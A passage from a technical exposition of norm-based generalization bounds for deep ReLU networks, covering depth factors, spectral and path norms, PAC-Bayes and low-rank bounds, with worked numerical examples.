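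This also links the bound to weight decay, which penalizes the sum A of all the squared weights. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that the geometric mean of the squared norms is at most their arithmetic mean, so the product M is at most (A/D)^(D/2), with equality when all layers have the same norm. With D = 10 layers and A = 40, M can be as large as 4^5 = 1,024.

For K classes, we could bound each score separately and add the K bounds. Golowich and colleagues note that we could also peel off a real-valued Lipschitz loss first and then continue with the vector-valued network in the same way, though they omit the details.

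### Limiting the weights into each neuron

The same argument works for a different limit, in which the absolute weights into each neuron of layer j add up to at most M_j. Let b be the largest absolute value of any input coordinate and d the number of coordinates. Then, as Golowich and colleagues prove,

Rad_S(F_D) ≤ 2b·√(D + 1 + ln d)·M/√n.

The proof now tracks the largest coordinate of Σ s_i u(x_i) instead of its length, because w·v is at most the sum of the absolute entries of w times the largest absolute entry of v. The largest coordinate after a layer involves only one neuron, so the reduction to a single neuron is immediate and no longer needs positive homogeneity. The proof therefore works for any activation with σ(0) = 0 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For activations other than the ReLU, step 3 requires the general contraction inequality, and *Inference for the Case Probability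 in High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (2020) outlines a proof that also starts from a single term.

The third change is at the inputs, where the random sum is now measured by its largest coordinate in absolute value. This is the largest of 2d numbers, the d coordinates and their negatives, and its exponential is at most the sum of their exponentials. Using that sum multiplies the expectation by up to 2d, and the logarithm turns this factor into the ln d under the root. For an image with 3,072 coordinates, ln d is only about 8, which is less than the amount added by making a ten-layer network ten times deeper.

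Neither limit is better for every network. A layer that passes on 1,024 values unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 32, but the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 1. A layer with a single active neuron and 1,024 incoming weights of 0.1 has a Frobenius norm of 3.2, but the absolute weights add up to 102. The two measures are equal for a square matrix whose entries all have the same absolute value. The comparison also depends on the inputs, since an image whose 3,072 coordinates lie between -1 and 1 has b ≤ 1 but can have a Euclidean norm of up to 55.

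With smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU, common substitutes for the ReLU, we cannot move scale from one layer to another without changing the function. Limiting the product of the layers' norms is then a weaker constraint than limiting each norm separately. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) therefore treats each activation as a family of rescaled versions, σ(st)/s for every scale s > 0, and peels over a finite grid of scales, which adds logarithmic terms under the square root. For the ReLU, all the rescaled versions are identical, and the paper recovers the bound of Golowich and colleagues. GELU's slope also reaches about 1.13, so the nine activations of a ten-layer network can multiply the bound by up to 3.

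### A ten-layer example

When B = 1, D = 10 and n = 60,000, the factor √(2 ln 2·D) + 1 is 4.72 and √n is 245. If every M_j is 1, the complexity is at most 4.72/245, or about 0.019. If every M_j is 2, the product is 1,024 and the bound rises to about 19.7.

The table compares the theorem with the older bound, in the form 2^D·BM/√n, at several depths.

| Depth | √D bound, M_j = 1 | 2^D bound, M_j = 1 | √D bound, M_j = 2 | 2^D bound, M_j = 2 |
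|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.044 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 4.2 | 19.7 | 4,280 |
| 20 | 0.026 | 4,280 | 26,800 | 4.5 billion |

With ten layers, the newer bound is smaller by a factor of 217. Using the original constant of Neyshabur and colleagues, the older bound would be about 3,030 instead of 4,280, which makes no practical difference. But only the factor from the ReLUs shrinks. The product of the norms still grows exponentially with depth whenever the typical layer norm is above 1, and Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a bounded product is "quite restrictive in practice".

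The guarantee contains twice the complexity, times the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Suppose that constant is 1 and we want this term to be 0.1. With every M_j equal to 2, we need

n = (2 × 4.72 × 1,024 / 0.1)² ≈ 9.4 billion

training examples. The older bound would require about 440 trillion. With every M_j equal to 1, about 8,900 examples are enough.

Keeping every norm at 1 is not enough to give a good bound, because it also shrinks the scores. The classes with M_j = 1 and M_j = 2 contain exactly the same classifiers, with scores that differ by a factor of 1,024. With M_j = 1, no score can exceed 1 in absolute value, so the logistic loss divided by ln 2 is at least 0.45. The bound depends on the margin relative to the product of the norms. For the term to be 0.1 with M_j = 2 and the original 60,000 examples, we could use a ramp loss with γ = 395. Nearly all training examples would then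 need a margin of at least 395, when the largest score that the limits allow is 1,024.

Most networks cannot come close to a score of 1,024, which requires every layer to stretch its input by a factor of 2. A matrix of Frobenius norm 2 can do that in only one direction. If each of the nine hidden matrices instead leaves four directions unchanged, it already has a Frobenius norm of 2, and the scores are at most 2. With γ = 2, the complexity term is 19.7, and reducing it to 0.1 would still take about 2.3 billion examples.

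According to the lecture notes, this kind of slack arises because the proof does not "coordinate" adjacent layers. Each round of peeling assumes the worst matrix within the norm limit, and the bound multiplies these worst cases, even if the trained network spreads its norm over many directions.

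## How far the dependence on depth and width can be reduced

The bound B(√(2 ln 2·D) + 1)·M/√n from the previous section does not depend on the width, but it still grows with √D. For at least some networks, this growth is an artifact of the proof.

### Chains of single neurons

Golowich and colleagues give the example of a network with only one neuron in each hidden layer. Its first matrix is a row vector w_1, and all its later matrices are numbers w_2, ..., w_D. If any of w_2, ..., w_{D-1} is negative, the next ReLU sets the output to zero for every input. Otherwise, positive homogeneity lets us move all the numbers to the front:

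f(x) = w_D × ... × w_2 × σ(w_1·x).

Each of these chains computes a single ReLU neuron times a number, however many layers it has. The contraction lemma bounds their complexity by 2BM/√n at every depth, where the factor of 2 allows for both signs of w_D. The √D theorem gives a bound of 4.7BM/√n for ten layers and 38BM/√n for a thousand.

Wider layers can pass on more than one number, so this calculation does not apply to them directly. But Golowich and colleagues show that some deep networks must contain a layer that passes on little more than one number.

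### A layer that is nearly rank 1

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors in certain perpendicular directions. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The two norms of a nonzero matrix are therefore equal only if it has a single nonzero singular value, that is, if it has rank 1.

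Consider a network without ReLUs in which every layer has Frobenius norm 1 and multiplies each coordinate by a separate factor. If the layers all divide their norm equally between the same two coordinates, each layer multiplies these coordinates by 0.71. After 20 layers, the signal is about a thousand times smaller. To prevent this shrinkage, nearly all the layers must concentrate their norm on the same coordinate, which makes them nearly rank 1.

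The general argument also covers ReLU networks. Suppose the product of the layers' Frobenius norms is at most M and the product of their spectral norms is at least Γ. Each layer's ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm is at least 1, and the product of these ratios is at most M/Γ.

1. Among the first r layers, at least one has a ratio of at most (M/Γ)^(1/r). Otherwise the product of the ratios would exceed M/Γ.
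2. Replace that layer's matrix W with a rank-1 matrix by keeping only its largest singular value. The spectral norm of the difference is the second-largest singular value, which is at most √(‖W‖_F² - ‖W‖²).
3. The other layers magnify this difference by at most their spectral norms. So no score changes by more than √((M/Γ)^(2/r) - 1) times the largest score that the spectral norms allow.

For M/Γ = 10, the change is at most 22% of that largest score if r = 100, and at most 7% if r = 1,000.

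A rank-1 matrix maps every input to a multiple of one fixed vector, so a single number determines its output. The layers up to this point form a network of at most r layers that outputs this number. The remaining layers compute a function of it, whose Lipschitz constant is at most the product of their spectral norms.

Functions of one variable add little complexity, however many layers compute them. Take all functions on the interval from -R to R that have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and equal 0 at 0. Golowich and colleagues divide the interval into steps of length ε and approximate each function by one that rises, falls or stays level on each step. At most 3^(2R/ε + 1) approximations are needed. For R = 1 and ε = 0.1 this is about 10 billion, but its logarithm is only 23. They use this count to show that composing a class F, with values between -R and R, with all such functions of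 Lipschitz constant L gives a complexity of at most a constant times

L × ( R/√n + (ln n)^(3/2) × Rad_S(F) ).

It remains to choose r. Leaving out the logarithm of n, the complexity of the first r layers contributes a term of order √(r/n), and the rank-1 replacement contributes one of order √(ln(M/Γ)/r). The first grows with r and the second shrinks. They balance when r is roughly √n, and both are then roughly n^(-1/4). For a loss with Lipschitz constant 1/γ, such as the ramp loss, the complexity of the loss class G satisfies

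Rad_S(G) ≤ C × (BM/γ) × min{ (ln n)^(3/4) × √(ln(M/Γ)) / n^(1/4), √(D/n) },

where C is an unspecified constant and ln(M/Γ) counts as 1 if it is smaller than that.

The first term in the minimum contains neither the depth nor the width, but it shrinks more slowly as the number of examples grows. Halving it takes about 16 times as many examples, compared with 4 times for the second term. With 60,000 examples and ln(M/Γ) = 1, the first term is smaller only for networks with more than about 8,900 layers.

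The lower limit Γ on the product of the spectral norms is a mild restriction. No score can exceed B times this product, so the product is at least γ/B for any network that reaches a margin of γ on even one example. Setting Γ = γ/B turns M/Γ into BM/γ, which already appears at the front of the bound.

The harder condition to meet is that M/Γ must stay small as the depth D grows. If every hidden layer's Frobenius norm is at least twice its spectral norm, ln(M/Γ) is at least (D - 1) ln 2, so the first term again grows at least as fast as √D. The first term is then worse than the second because it also falls more slowly with n.

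The same method can remove the depth from other bounds, but the more strongly a bound depends on depth, the more slowly the resulting bound shrinks with n. Starting from a bound that grows like D^(3/2), the balance gives a rate of about n^(-1/8) under Frobenius norm limits.

### Keeping more than one singular value

Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, obtain a depth-free bound with weaker limits on the weights. They limit the first layer's Frobenius norm to M_1 but limit only the spectral norms of the other layers. Let L be the product of those spectral limits. Keeping only the first layer's singular values above ε/L approximates every score to within ε. At most L²M_1²/ε² singular values are kept, because the squares of all the singular values add up to at most M_1². The rest of the network is then a Lipschitz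 function of that many variables.

The number of functions needed to approximate all Lipschitz functions of k variables grows very quickly with k, and the bound inherits this growth. For inputs of norm at most 1, the complexity is at most ε if

n ≥ (L·M_1/ε)^(c·L²·M_1²/ε²)

for some constant c. Neither depth nor width appears. But with L = M_1 = 2, ε = 0.1 and c = 1, the required number of examples has more than 2,500 digits.

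Magen and Shamir also prove that an exponential number of examples is sometimes necessary for a single matrix followed by a Lipschitz function of many variables. Their function can combine the coordinates in complicated ways, so the result doesn't show that ReLU networks need as many.

Without the Frobenius limit on the first layer, one can still derive a bound from the fact that the whole network is a Lipschitz function of its input. Golowich and colleagues note that this bound is proportional to n^(-1/d) for inputs with d coordinates. For images with 3,072 coordinates, increasing n from 1 to 60,000 examples reduces the bound by only 0.4%.

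### Peeling in blocks

The rank-1 argument works best when the Frobenius and spectral norms are close. Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, removes the depth factor when they are far apart, while keeping the 1/√n rate.

Let S_j ≤ M_j be a limit on the spectral norm of layer j, in addition to the limit M_j on its Frobenius norm, and define

R(d) = (S_1 × ... × S_d) / (M_1 × ... × M_d), with R(0) = 1.

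In the proof of the √D theorem, λ balances the (ln 2)/λ that peeling adds per layer against the term λM²B²n/2 for the random fluctuations of Σ s_i x_i. Sellke improves the bound by stopping the peeling at an intermediate layer d and bounding the fluctuations of the largest Σ s_i f(x_i) over all d-layer networks within the limits. No score is larger than B times the product of the first d spectral norms, so changing one sign moves this maximum by at most 2B times that product. The fluctuation term is therefore multiplied by R(d)², which allows a larger λ for all the layers above d.

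The full proof divides the network into blocks and chooses a new λ for each. A block that begins just above layer a and ends at layer b adds at most

5 × R(a) × √(b - a) × BM/√n.

The proof of Golowich and colleagues uses one block for the whole network, so R(a) is R(0) = 1 throughout. Sellke ends each block once R(d) has fallen by about half, which gives

Rad_S(F) ≤ 15 × (BM/√n) × √( R(0) + R(1) + ... + R(D-1) ).

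If S_j/M_j = 1/2 in every layer, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which is less than 2, so the complexity is at most 21.2BM/√n at any depth. If the ratio is 1 in every layer, the sum is D, and the bound grows like √D as before. The table compares the factors in front of BM/√n.

| Depth | Golowich and colleagues | Sellke, ratio 1/2 | Sellke, ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 21.2 | 47 |
| 100 | 12.8 | 21.2 | 150 |
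| 1,000 | 38.2 | 21.2 | 474 |

Because of the constant 15, the new bound is smaller than the older one only for very deep networks. Adding up the blocks directly gives a smaller factor. With a ratio of 1/2 and blocks of two layers, the factor is at most 9.4, which makes the new bound smaller than the older one from about 52 layers on.

The order of the layers also matters. A ratio of 1/2 in only the first layer reduces the sum from D to about D/2, while the same ratio in only the last layer doesn't change it. Wide layers that preserve many directions help the most. A layer that passes on 1,024 values unchanged has a ratio of 1/32, and if all layers are like this, the sum is about 1.03.

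The overall bound is still large for such layers because it contains the full product of the Frobenius norms. In the earlier ten-layer example whose hidden matrices leave four directions unchanged, the ratio in the hidden layers is 1/2, but M is still 1,024. With B = 1 and 60,000 examples, two-layer blocks give an upper bound of 39 on the complexity, while the √D theorem gives 19.7.

Sellke's theorem also requires limits on two norms of every layer. To apply it with the norms measured after training, we would need to use the doubling method for all of these limits, which adds a term of order √(D/n) to the bound on the gap. This term is small because the norms do not multiply it. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) mentions a similar √D term for a bound that limits norms and ranks.

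### What no bound can avoid

The chains of single neurons show that the product of the norms has to appear. Suppose that all n inputs are the same vector of norm B, that w_1 points in its direction, and that w_2, ..., w_{D-1} are positive. With every weight at its limit, the score is BM or -BM, depending on the sign of w_D. Choosing that sign to match the random signs gives a complexity of

(BM/n) × E|Σ s_i| ≈ 0.8BM/√n.

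These are ReLU networks within the Frobenius limits, so the largest complexity of the class over all inputs of norm at most B is between 0.8BM/√n and (√(2 ln 2·D) + 1)BM/√n. The upper bound is 5.9 times the lower bound for ten layers and 16 times for a hundred. Replacing M with something much smaller requires information about the networks or the data beyond the norm limits.

Bartlett and colleagues prove a related lower bound for ReLU networks with at least two neurons in each hidden layer. On any set of inputs, the complexity is at least proportional to the limit on the product of the spectral norms. They point out that the spectral norm of the product of the matrices could not replace the product of the spectral norms in this bound. For example, if W_1 is the column (1, -1) and W_2 is the row (1, 1), then W_2W_1 is 0, but the network computes σ(x) + σ(-x) = |x|.

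Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound that also involves the width. For matrices with limited spectral norms, they find inputs and a loss with Lipschitz constant 1/γ for which the complexity is at least a constant times

(B/γ) × (product of the spectral limits) × √(h/n).

To see where the factor √h comes from, suppose the first matrix is diagonal with entries a_1, ..., a_h, and the activation outputs the largest coordinate of the vector it receives. Each input is B times a coordinate vector, and each of the h coordinates appears in a group of about n/h inputs. On the group for coordinate k, the activation outputs B·max{0, a_k}, so each a_k can be chosen separately to fit the random signs in its group. Each group adds about √(n/h) to the sum, so the h groups together add about √(nh), and dividing by n gives √(h/n).

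A spectral limit of 1 allows every a_k to be 1, but under a Frobenius limit of 1, equal a_k can be at most 1/√h, which cancels the factor √h. The lower bound for Frobenius limits is therefore of order BM/(γ√n).

For networks with more than one layer, this construction needs an activation that combines coordinates. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so the theorem is not a lower bound for deep ReLU networks. The theorem has a factor of the square root of the width but no depth factor, although Sellke cites it as showing that bounds based on spectral norms must depend on depth.

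*The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) shows that limiting the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer is enough for a bound independent of width, but limiting its spectral norm is not enough in general. A spectral limit is enough for sufficiently smooth activations, including in deeper networks, and for certain convolutional networks.

Constraining the norm of each neuron's weights separately can lead to a much stronger dependence on width. *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (2026) studies online learning, where examples arrive one at a time, for networks in which the weights into every neuron have Euclidean norm at most 1. Its bound grows like h^D up to logarithmic factors.

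### Recent results on the depth factor

The lower bound for Frobenius limits has no depth factor, but the best general upper bound still has √D. The same gap exists when the sum of the absolute weights into each neuron is limited. For that case, *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) gives a lower bound that does apply to ReLU networks. Two hidden neurons compute σ(x_j) and σ(-x_j), and their difference is x_j, so the class contains linear functions of any single coordinate. The complexity is therefore at least 0.35Ms/√n, where M is now the product of the limits on these sums and s is the largest root mean square of any input coordinate. The paper's upper bound still grows like √(D + ln d). For ten layers and 3,072 input coordinates, each equal to 1 or -1, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 17.

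*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* proves that the depth factor disappears when the input is a single number between -1 and 1 and the network has biases. Let C_1 be the class of functions wx + b with w and b between -1 and 1. For D ≥ 2, let C_D contain all sums Σ v_k σ(f_k(x)) with f_k in C_{D-1} and Σ |v_k| ≤ 1, together with the limits of such sums. For every depth D, each function in C_D is then a function in C_2 multiplied by a constant of at most 2, so the complexity of C_D is at most twice that of the two-layer class C_2.

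The proof tracks a quantity I(f), the sum of all the changes in the slope of f, plus two terms for its values and slopes at the ends of the interval. I(f) is at most 2 for every function in C_1. The network's weighted sums cannot raise this limit. Applying a ReLU can create new kinks where f crosses zero, but the paper shows that it never increases I(f). So I(f) ≤ 2 at every depth, and any function with I(f) ≤ 2 is a function in C_2 multiplied by at most 2.

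This result also applies to limits on the Frobenius norms. The paper shows that a ReLU network whose squared weights add up to at most D belongs to C_D. By rescaling the layers, we can conclude that a network whose Frobenius norms multiply to at most M is M times a function in C_D. The factor √D is therefore unnecessary for networks with one input and a bias.

The result holds even though deep networks can produce rapidly oscillating functions with very few neurons. In one well-known example, composing a triangle-shaped function with itself ten times gives a sawtooth with 1,023 kinks. A deep network can compute this sawtooth with three neurons per hidden layer, while a two-layer network needs at least 1,023 neurons. The paper defines a function's norm as the factor by which C_D must grow to include the function, and the sawtooth's norm is at least about a million at every depth. The oscillations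 depend on every layer magnifying its input, and this magnification increases the norm.

With more inputs, the same limit on oscillation holds along every straight line, but this is not enough to remove √D from the complexity bound. Deeper classes also contain new kinds of functions. With two or more inputs, for example, three layers can represent some pyramid-shaped functions that no two-layer network of finite norm can, even with unlimited width. The paper leaves open how much larger the deeper classes are, and calls a closely related problem about the number of functions needed to approximate them "highly nontrivial".

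*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) gives a complexity bound with no explicit depth factor for networks that stay close to their random initial weights. An earlier bound contained factors such as 4^D or D^(3/2). The new proof relies on bounding the networks' Lipschitz constants near initialization, so it does not cover every network whose weights satisfy given Frobenius norm limits.

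The question still appears to be open for the full class with many inputs. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) still relies on earlier Rademacher bounds to analyze ReLU networks with bounded Frobenius norms. Removing √D would make little practical difference at moderate depths, because the product of the norms would remain.

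## Bounds from spectral norms, path norms and rank

The product of the Frobenius norms can grow exponentially with depth even in a network that magnifies nothing. Ledent, Alves and Lei give a simple case in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*. Suppose that every layer's matrix has r singular values equal to 1 and no others. Its spectral norm is 1, so no score exceeds B, but its Frobenius norm is √r. The product of D such norms is r^(D/2), and the bound of Golowich and colleagues is of order B·r^(D/2)·√(D/n). It is small only if n is well above r^D, which is 10 billion for r = 10 and ten layers. (With a single score, the last matrix has rank 1 and the exponent is D - 1.)

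A product of spectral norms would avoid this growth, since it equals 1 here. As the previous section showed, spectral norms alone are not enough for a bound that is independent of width, so the bound also needs a second measure of each matrix.

### Covering the network layer by layer

A cover of a set at scale ε is a finite collection of points such that every member of the set is within ε of one of them. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest cover. Bartlett and colleagues cover the possible outputs of one layer, combine the layers, and convert the covering number of the whole network into Rademacher complexity.

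Each row of W_j holds the incoming weights of one neuron. Let T_j be the sum of the Euclidean lengths of these rows, which is between 1 and √h times the Frobenius norm of W_j. Let b² be the total squared length of the layer's inputs over all n examples. Before the ReLU, the layer's outputs on these examples are a weighted sum of pieces, each of which passes one input coordinate to one neuron. If we scale every piece to length 1, the absolute values of the coefficients in this sum add up to at most T_j·b, by Cauchy-Schwarz.

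Now draw k pieces at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and use their average, multiplied by the total weight, as an approximation. Its expected squared error is at most (T_j·b)²/k, so at least one draw must be that accurate. This argument is known as Maurey's lemma. It shows that k = (T_j·b/ε)² pieces are enough for an error of ε. An h-by-h matrix has 2h² possible pieces, counting both signs, so there are at most (2h²)^k ways to choose k of them. Apart from rounding k up,

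ln N(ε) ≤ (T_j·b/ε)²·ln(2h²).

For h = 1,024 and an error of T_j·b/10, we need 100 pieces, and the logarithm is at most 1,456. For a grid with just two values for each of the million weights, the logarithm would be about 727,000.

The next step is to track how an error in one layer grows in the layers above it. Suppose that replacing W_j with a matrix from its cover changes the layer's output by at most ε_j. The ReLU cannot enlarge this error, and each later matrix multiplies it by at most its spectral norm. Let S_j be the limit on the spectral norm of layer j, as before, and let L = S_1 × ... × S_D. The inputs to layer j have a total length of at most B√n times the product of the earlier limits. If layer j may contribute η_j to the error in the final scores, the logarithm of its covering number is therefore at most

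(B√n·L·(T_j/S_j)/η_j)²·ln(2h²).

Each choice of matrix in one layer requires its own cover of the next, so the sizes of the covers multiply and their logarithms add up. Dividing the total error ε between the layers in the best way gives

ln N(ε) ≤ B²·n·L²·Q²·ln(2h²)/ε², where Q = (Σ (T_j/S_j)^(2/3))^(3/2).

The unusual exponents in Q come from this division of the error.

The last step uses Dudley's integral. For losses between 0 and 1 and any α > 0,

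Rad_S(G) ≤ 4α/√n + (12/n) ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε,

where the integral runs from α to √n and N(ε) now refers to the losses. The proof approximates each function by a sequence of covers, each twice as fine as the one before, and applies Massart's lemma to every step from one cover to the next. The multi-class ramp loss changes by at most 2/γ per unit change in the scores, so we can use the cover of the scores at scale γε/2. With α = 1/√n, the integral becomes a logarithm and

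Rad_S(G) ≤ 4/n + 24·(B·L·Q/(γ√n))·√(ln(2h²))·ln n.

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether one can prove such a bound without covering numbers.

### What the spectral bound measures

The published theorem holds for all networks and all margins γ > 0 at once, so S_j and T_j can be the norms measured after training. With probability at least 1 - δ,

R(f) ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( B·L·Q·ln h/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

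where Õ hides constants and further logarithmic factors.

B·L is the largest score that the spectral norms allow, so B·L/γ compares it with the margin. Q measures how widely each matrix spreads its weights over the neurons. The ratio T_j/S_j is 1 for a matrix with a single nonzero row, r for one that keeps r coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and about h/2 for a large square matrix with independent random entries. Rescaling a layer changes L and the margins by the same factor and does not change Q.

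If every layer has the same ratio, Q is D^(3/2) times that ratio. The bound is therefore polynomial in depth when the spectral norms are close to 1 and exponential when they are typically larger.

Suppose that every hidden matrix leaves four coordinates unchanged and sets the rest to zero, and that the last matrix is a row with Euclidean norm 1. With ten layers, the product of the Frobenius norms is 512, while L = 1 and Q = 115. But the covering bound has larger constants and logarithmic factors. For two classes, a width of 1,024 and 60,000 examples, it is about 24 times larger than the bound of Golowich and colleagues at ten layers. It becomes smaller at 16 layers, and at 20 layers it is smaller by a factor of 19.

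### True and random labels on CIFAR-10

To test whether the bound increases with the difficulty of a task, Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels, using stochastic gradient descent without weight decay or other regularization. During training, the product of the spectral norms rose together with the gap between test and training error, and the product was larger for random labels. It kept growing after the gap had leveled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

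The margins had similar distributions for true and random labels, but once divided by the bound's complexity factor, without its logarithms, they were clearly smaller for random labels. These normalized margins were much larger for MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, than for CIFAR-10. Replacing the CIFAR-10 images with random noise of the same mean and covariance reduced the normalized margins more than randomizing the labels did.

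The ranking of the tasks is therefore mostly as one would hope. CIFAR-100 is less convincing because its normalized margins were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels, even though a network can beat chance on CIFAR-100 but not on random labels. The experiment also compares only relative sizes, so it supports the bound as a measure of difficulty but does not show that the bound is below 1.

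The published plots use the sum of all absolute weights as the second norm instead of T_j. Bartlett and colleagues also tried T_j and the Frobenius norm and found negligible differences.

### The PAC-Bayes version

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, derive a similar bound without covers. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the average error rate of a network with random noise in its weights. The bound on the gap grows with the square root of KL/n, where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from a prior distribution chosen before seeing the data.

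If the noise and the prior are both Gaussian with variance σ² per weight, and the prior is centered at zero, then

KL = (‖W_1‖_F² + ... + ‖W_D‖_F²)/(2σ²).

More noise makes the bound smaller, but too much would change the predictions. The proof therefore requires that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4. When this holds, any correct prediction with a margin above γ stays correct.

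To find out how much noise this permits, let U_j be the noise added to W_j, with a spectral norm of at most S_j/D. Each layer then magnifies earlier errors by at most S_j(1 + 1/D). Since (1 + 1/D)^D is at most e, no score changes by more than

e·B·L·Σ ‖U_j‖/S_j.

The spectral norm of an h-by-h Gaussian noise matrix is of order σ√h, up to logarithms. Rescaling the layers to equal spectral norms and choosing the largest permitted σ gives a gap of order

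(B·L/(γ√n))·D·√(h ln(Dh))·√(Σ ‖W_j‖_F²/S_j²).

The PAC-Bayes bound has the same factor B·L/γ as the covering bound, but D√h·√(Σ ‖W_j‖_F²/S_j²) replaces Q. In the ten-layer example above, this new factor is 1,946, while Q is 115. Bartlett and colleagues show that the covering bound implies the PAC-Bayes bound up to logarithmic factors, because T_j is at most √h times the Frobenius norm of W_j. The two bounds are close if all rows have similar lengths and all layers have similar norms. An earlier version of the covering bound used the sum of the absolute values of all weights and was worse than the PAC-Bayes bound for dense matrices.

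Neyshabur and colleagues also examine when their bound is tighter than the VC bound, which depends on the number of weights. Even if B·L/γ is only 1, each matrix's Frobenius norm must be well below √(h/D) times its spectral norm. For ten layers of width 1,024, √(h/D) is about 10, while the ratio of the two norms for a random square matrix is about 16. Norm bounds can therefore beat the VC bound only if training gives the matrices some structure, such as similar rows.

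Adding equally large noise to every weight gives a looser bound than necessary if the scores are much more sensitive to some weights than to others. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) let the noise vary with this sensitivity in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*. They recover several earlier bounds as special cases and obtain others that are at least as tight.

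### The path norm

Spectral and Frobenius norms treat each layer separately. The path norm instead follows the connections through the whole network. For a two-layer network with one score, let w_j be the incoming weights of hidden neuron j and v_j its outgoing weight. The path norm is

κ = Σ |v_j|·‖w_j‖.

For a deeper network, take every path from a first-layer neuron to the output, multiply the absolute weights along it by the length of that neuron's row in W_1, and add up the results. (Another common version starts the paths at the input coordinates.)

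The two-layer network from the first section has rows (1, -1) and (0, 2) and outgoing weights 2 and -0.5. Its path norm is 2√2 + 1 ≈ 3.83, close to its true Lipschitz constant of 3.61. Multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the function and the path norm unchanged but raises the sum of squared weights from 10.25 to about 600.

Rescaling a single neuron also leaves the path norm unchanged, but it can change the product of the Frobenius norms. If we double the second neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight, that product rises from 5.05 to 8.55. For two layers, the smallest sum of squared weights that rescaling can achieve is 2κ, because |v_j|² + ‖w_j‖² is at least 2|v_j|·‖w_j‖, with equality when |v_j| = ‖w_j‖. Once the neurons are balanced in this way, weight decay amounts to a penalty on the path norm.

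Rescaling also leads to a complexity bound:

1. Divide the incoming weights of each first-layer neuron by their Euclidean length, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number.
2. In each later hidden layer, do the same with the sum of the absolute incoming weights.
3. The function has not changed, every hidden neuron now has incoming weights of size 1, and the absolute weights into the output add up to κ.
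4. Peel the later layers with the argument for absolute weights from Golowich and colleagues, and the first layer with the one for Euclidean norms.

For networks with path norm at most κ, this gives

Rad_S(F) ≤ B(√(2 ln 2·D) + 1)·κ/√n.

For two layers, Lei and Xie state the simpler bound 2Bκ/√n. By Cauchy-Schwarz, κ is at most the product of the Frobenius norms, so the path-norm bound is never larger than the Frobenius bound.

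The path norm can be much smaller than the product of the Frobenius norms. In the ten-layer example, if the last row consists of four weights of 1/2, the path norm is 2 and the product of the Frobenius norms is 512. But if hidden layers 2 to 9 also rotate the four values, using a matrix whose 16 nonzero entries are all 1/2 or -1/2, the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 2, and the path norm rises to 512 too. The path norm ignores signs, so it does not reflect the cancellations that keep a rotation from stretching its input. The spectral norms and T_j do not change.

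### Measuring from the initial weights

Training starts from random weights, which can account for most of a wide network's norm. Lei and Xie note that gradient methods often move the weights a distance much smaller than the weights' norm. A bound that depends on this distance can then be much smaller than one that depends on the norm, and it is still valid because the initial weights do not depend on the training data.

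The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues already allows us to subtract a fixed reference matrix from W_j before calculating T_j, although S_j still depends on the whole matrix. The identity is a natural reference for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input. At a width of 1,024, the identity has T_j = 1,024, and subtracting it leaves only the correction. When the reference is the random initial weights, however, the remaining T_j can still be √h times the Frobenius distance between the initial and final weights.

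Lei and Xie reduce this dependence on width to a logarithm for networks with one hidden layer. They use the path norm of the change,

κ_0 = Σ |v_j|·‖w_j - w_j⁰‖,

where w_j⁰ holds the initial weights of neuron j. If κ_0 also stands for the largest value of this norm in the class, and V is the limit on the length of the output weights, their bound for one score implies

Rad_S(F) ≤ (V/n)·√(Σ σ(w_j⁰·x_i)²) + (B·κ_0/√n)·(4.24 + c_h),

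where the sum runs over all neurons and examples. The first term is the complexity of a linear predictor that uses the initial hidden units as fixed features. The second accounts for the movement of the hidden weights. With the usual limits on the Frobenius norms, c_h is only about 7.8 at a width of 64 and 11.5 at a width of 262,144.

Positive homogeneity no longer helps, because we cannot move the length of w_j - w_j⁰ outside the ReLU. The proof separately treats neurons that barely move. For the others, it divides the change in each neuron's output by the distance moved and groups the distances into ranges that double in size. The bound then depends only logarithmically on the number of neurons and ranges. This argument also works for other Lipschitz activations.

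The improvement is largest when few neurons move. If all output weights are 1/√h and only one neuron changes, κ_0 is the distance it moves divided by √h, while the product of the Frobenius norms, ‖v‖·‖W - W⁰‖_F, is the full distance. Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to logarithms if the hidden weights may move further than the length of the shortest initial weight vector. Their upper bound stays below 1 in experiments with two-class image tasks, but it does not cover deeper networks.

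### Matrices of approximately low rank

An h-by-h matrix of rank r is the product of an h-by-r and an r-by-h matrix, so about 2hr numbers describe it. Counting these numbers avoids the exponential growth in the example that opened this section. Ledent and colleagues prove that a sample size of order D²·h·r is enough for matrices of rank r, up to logarithmic factors. For rank 10, ten layers and a width of 1,024, this is about a million, compared with 105 million when counting all the weights and 10 billion for the Frobenius bound.

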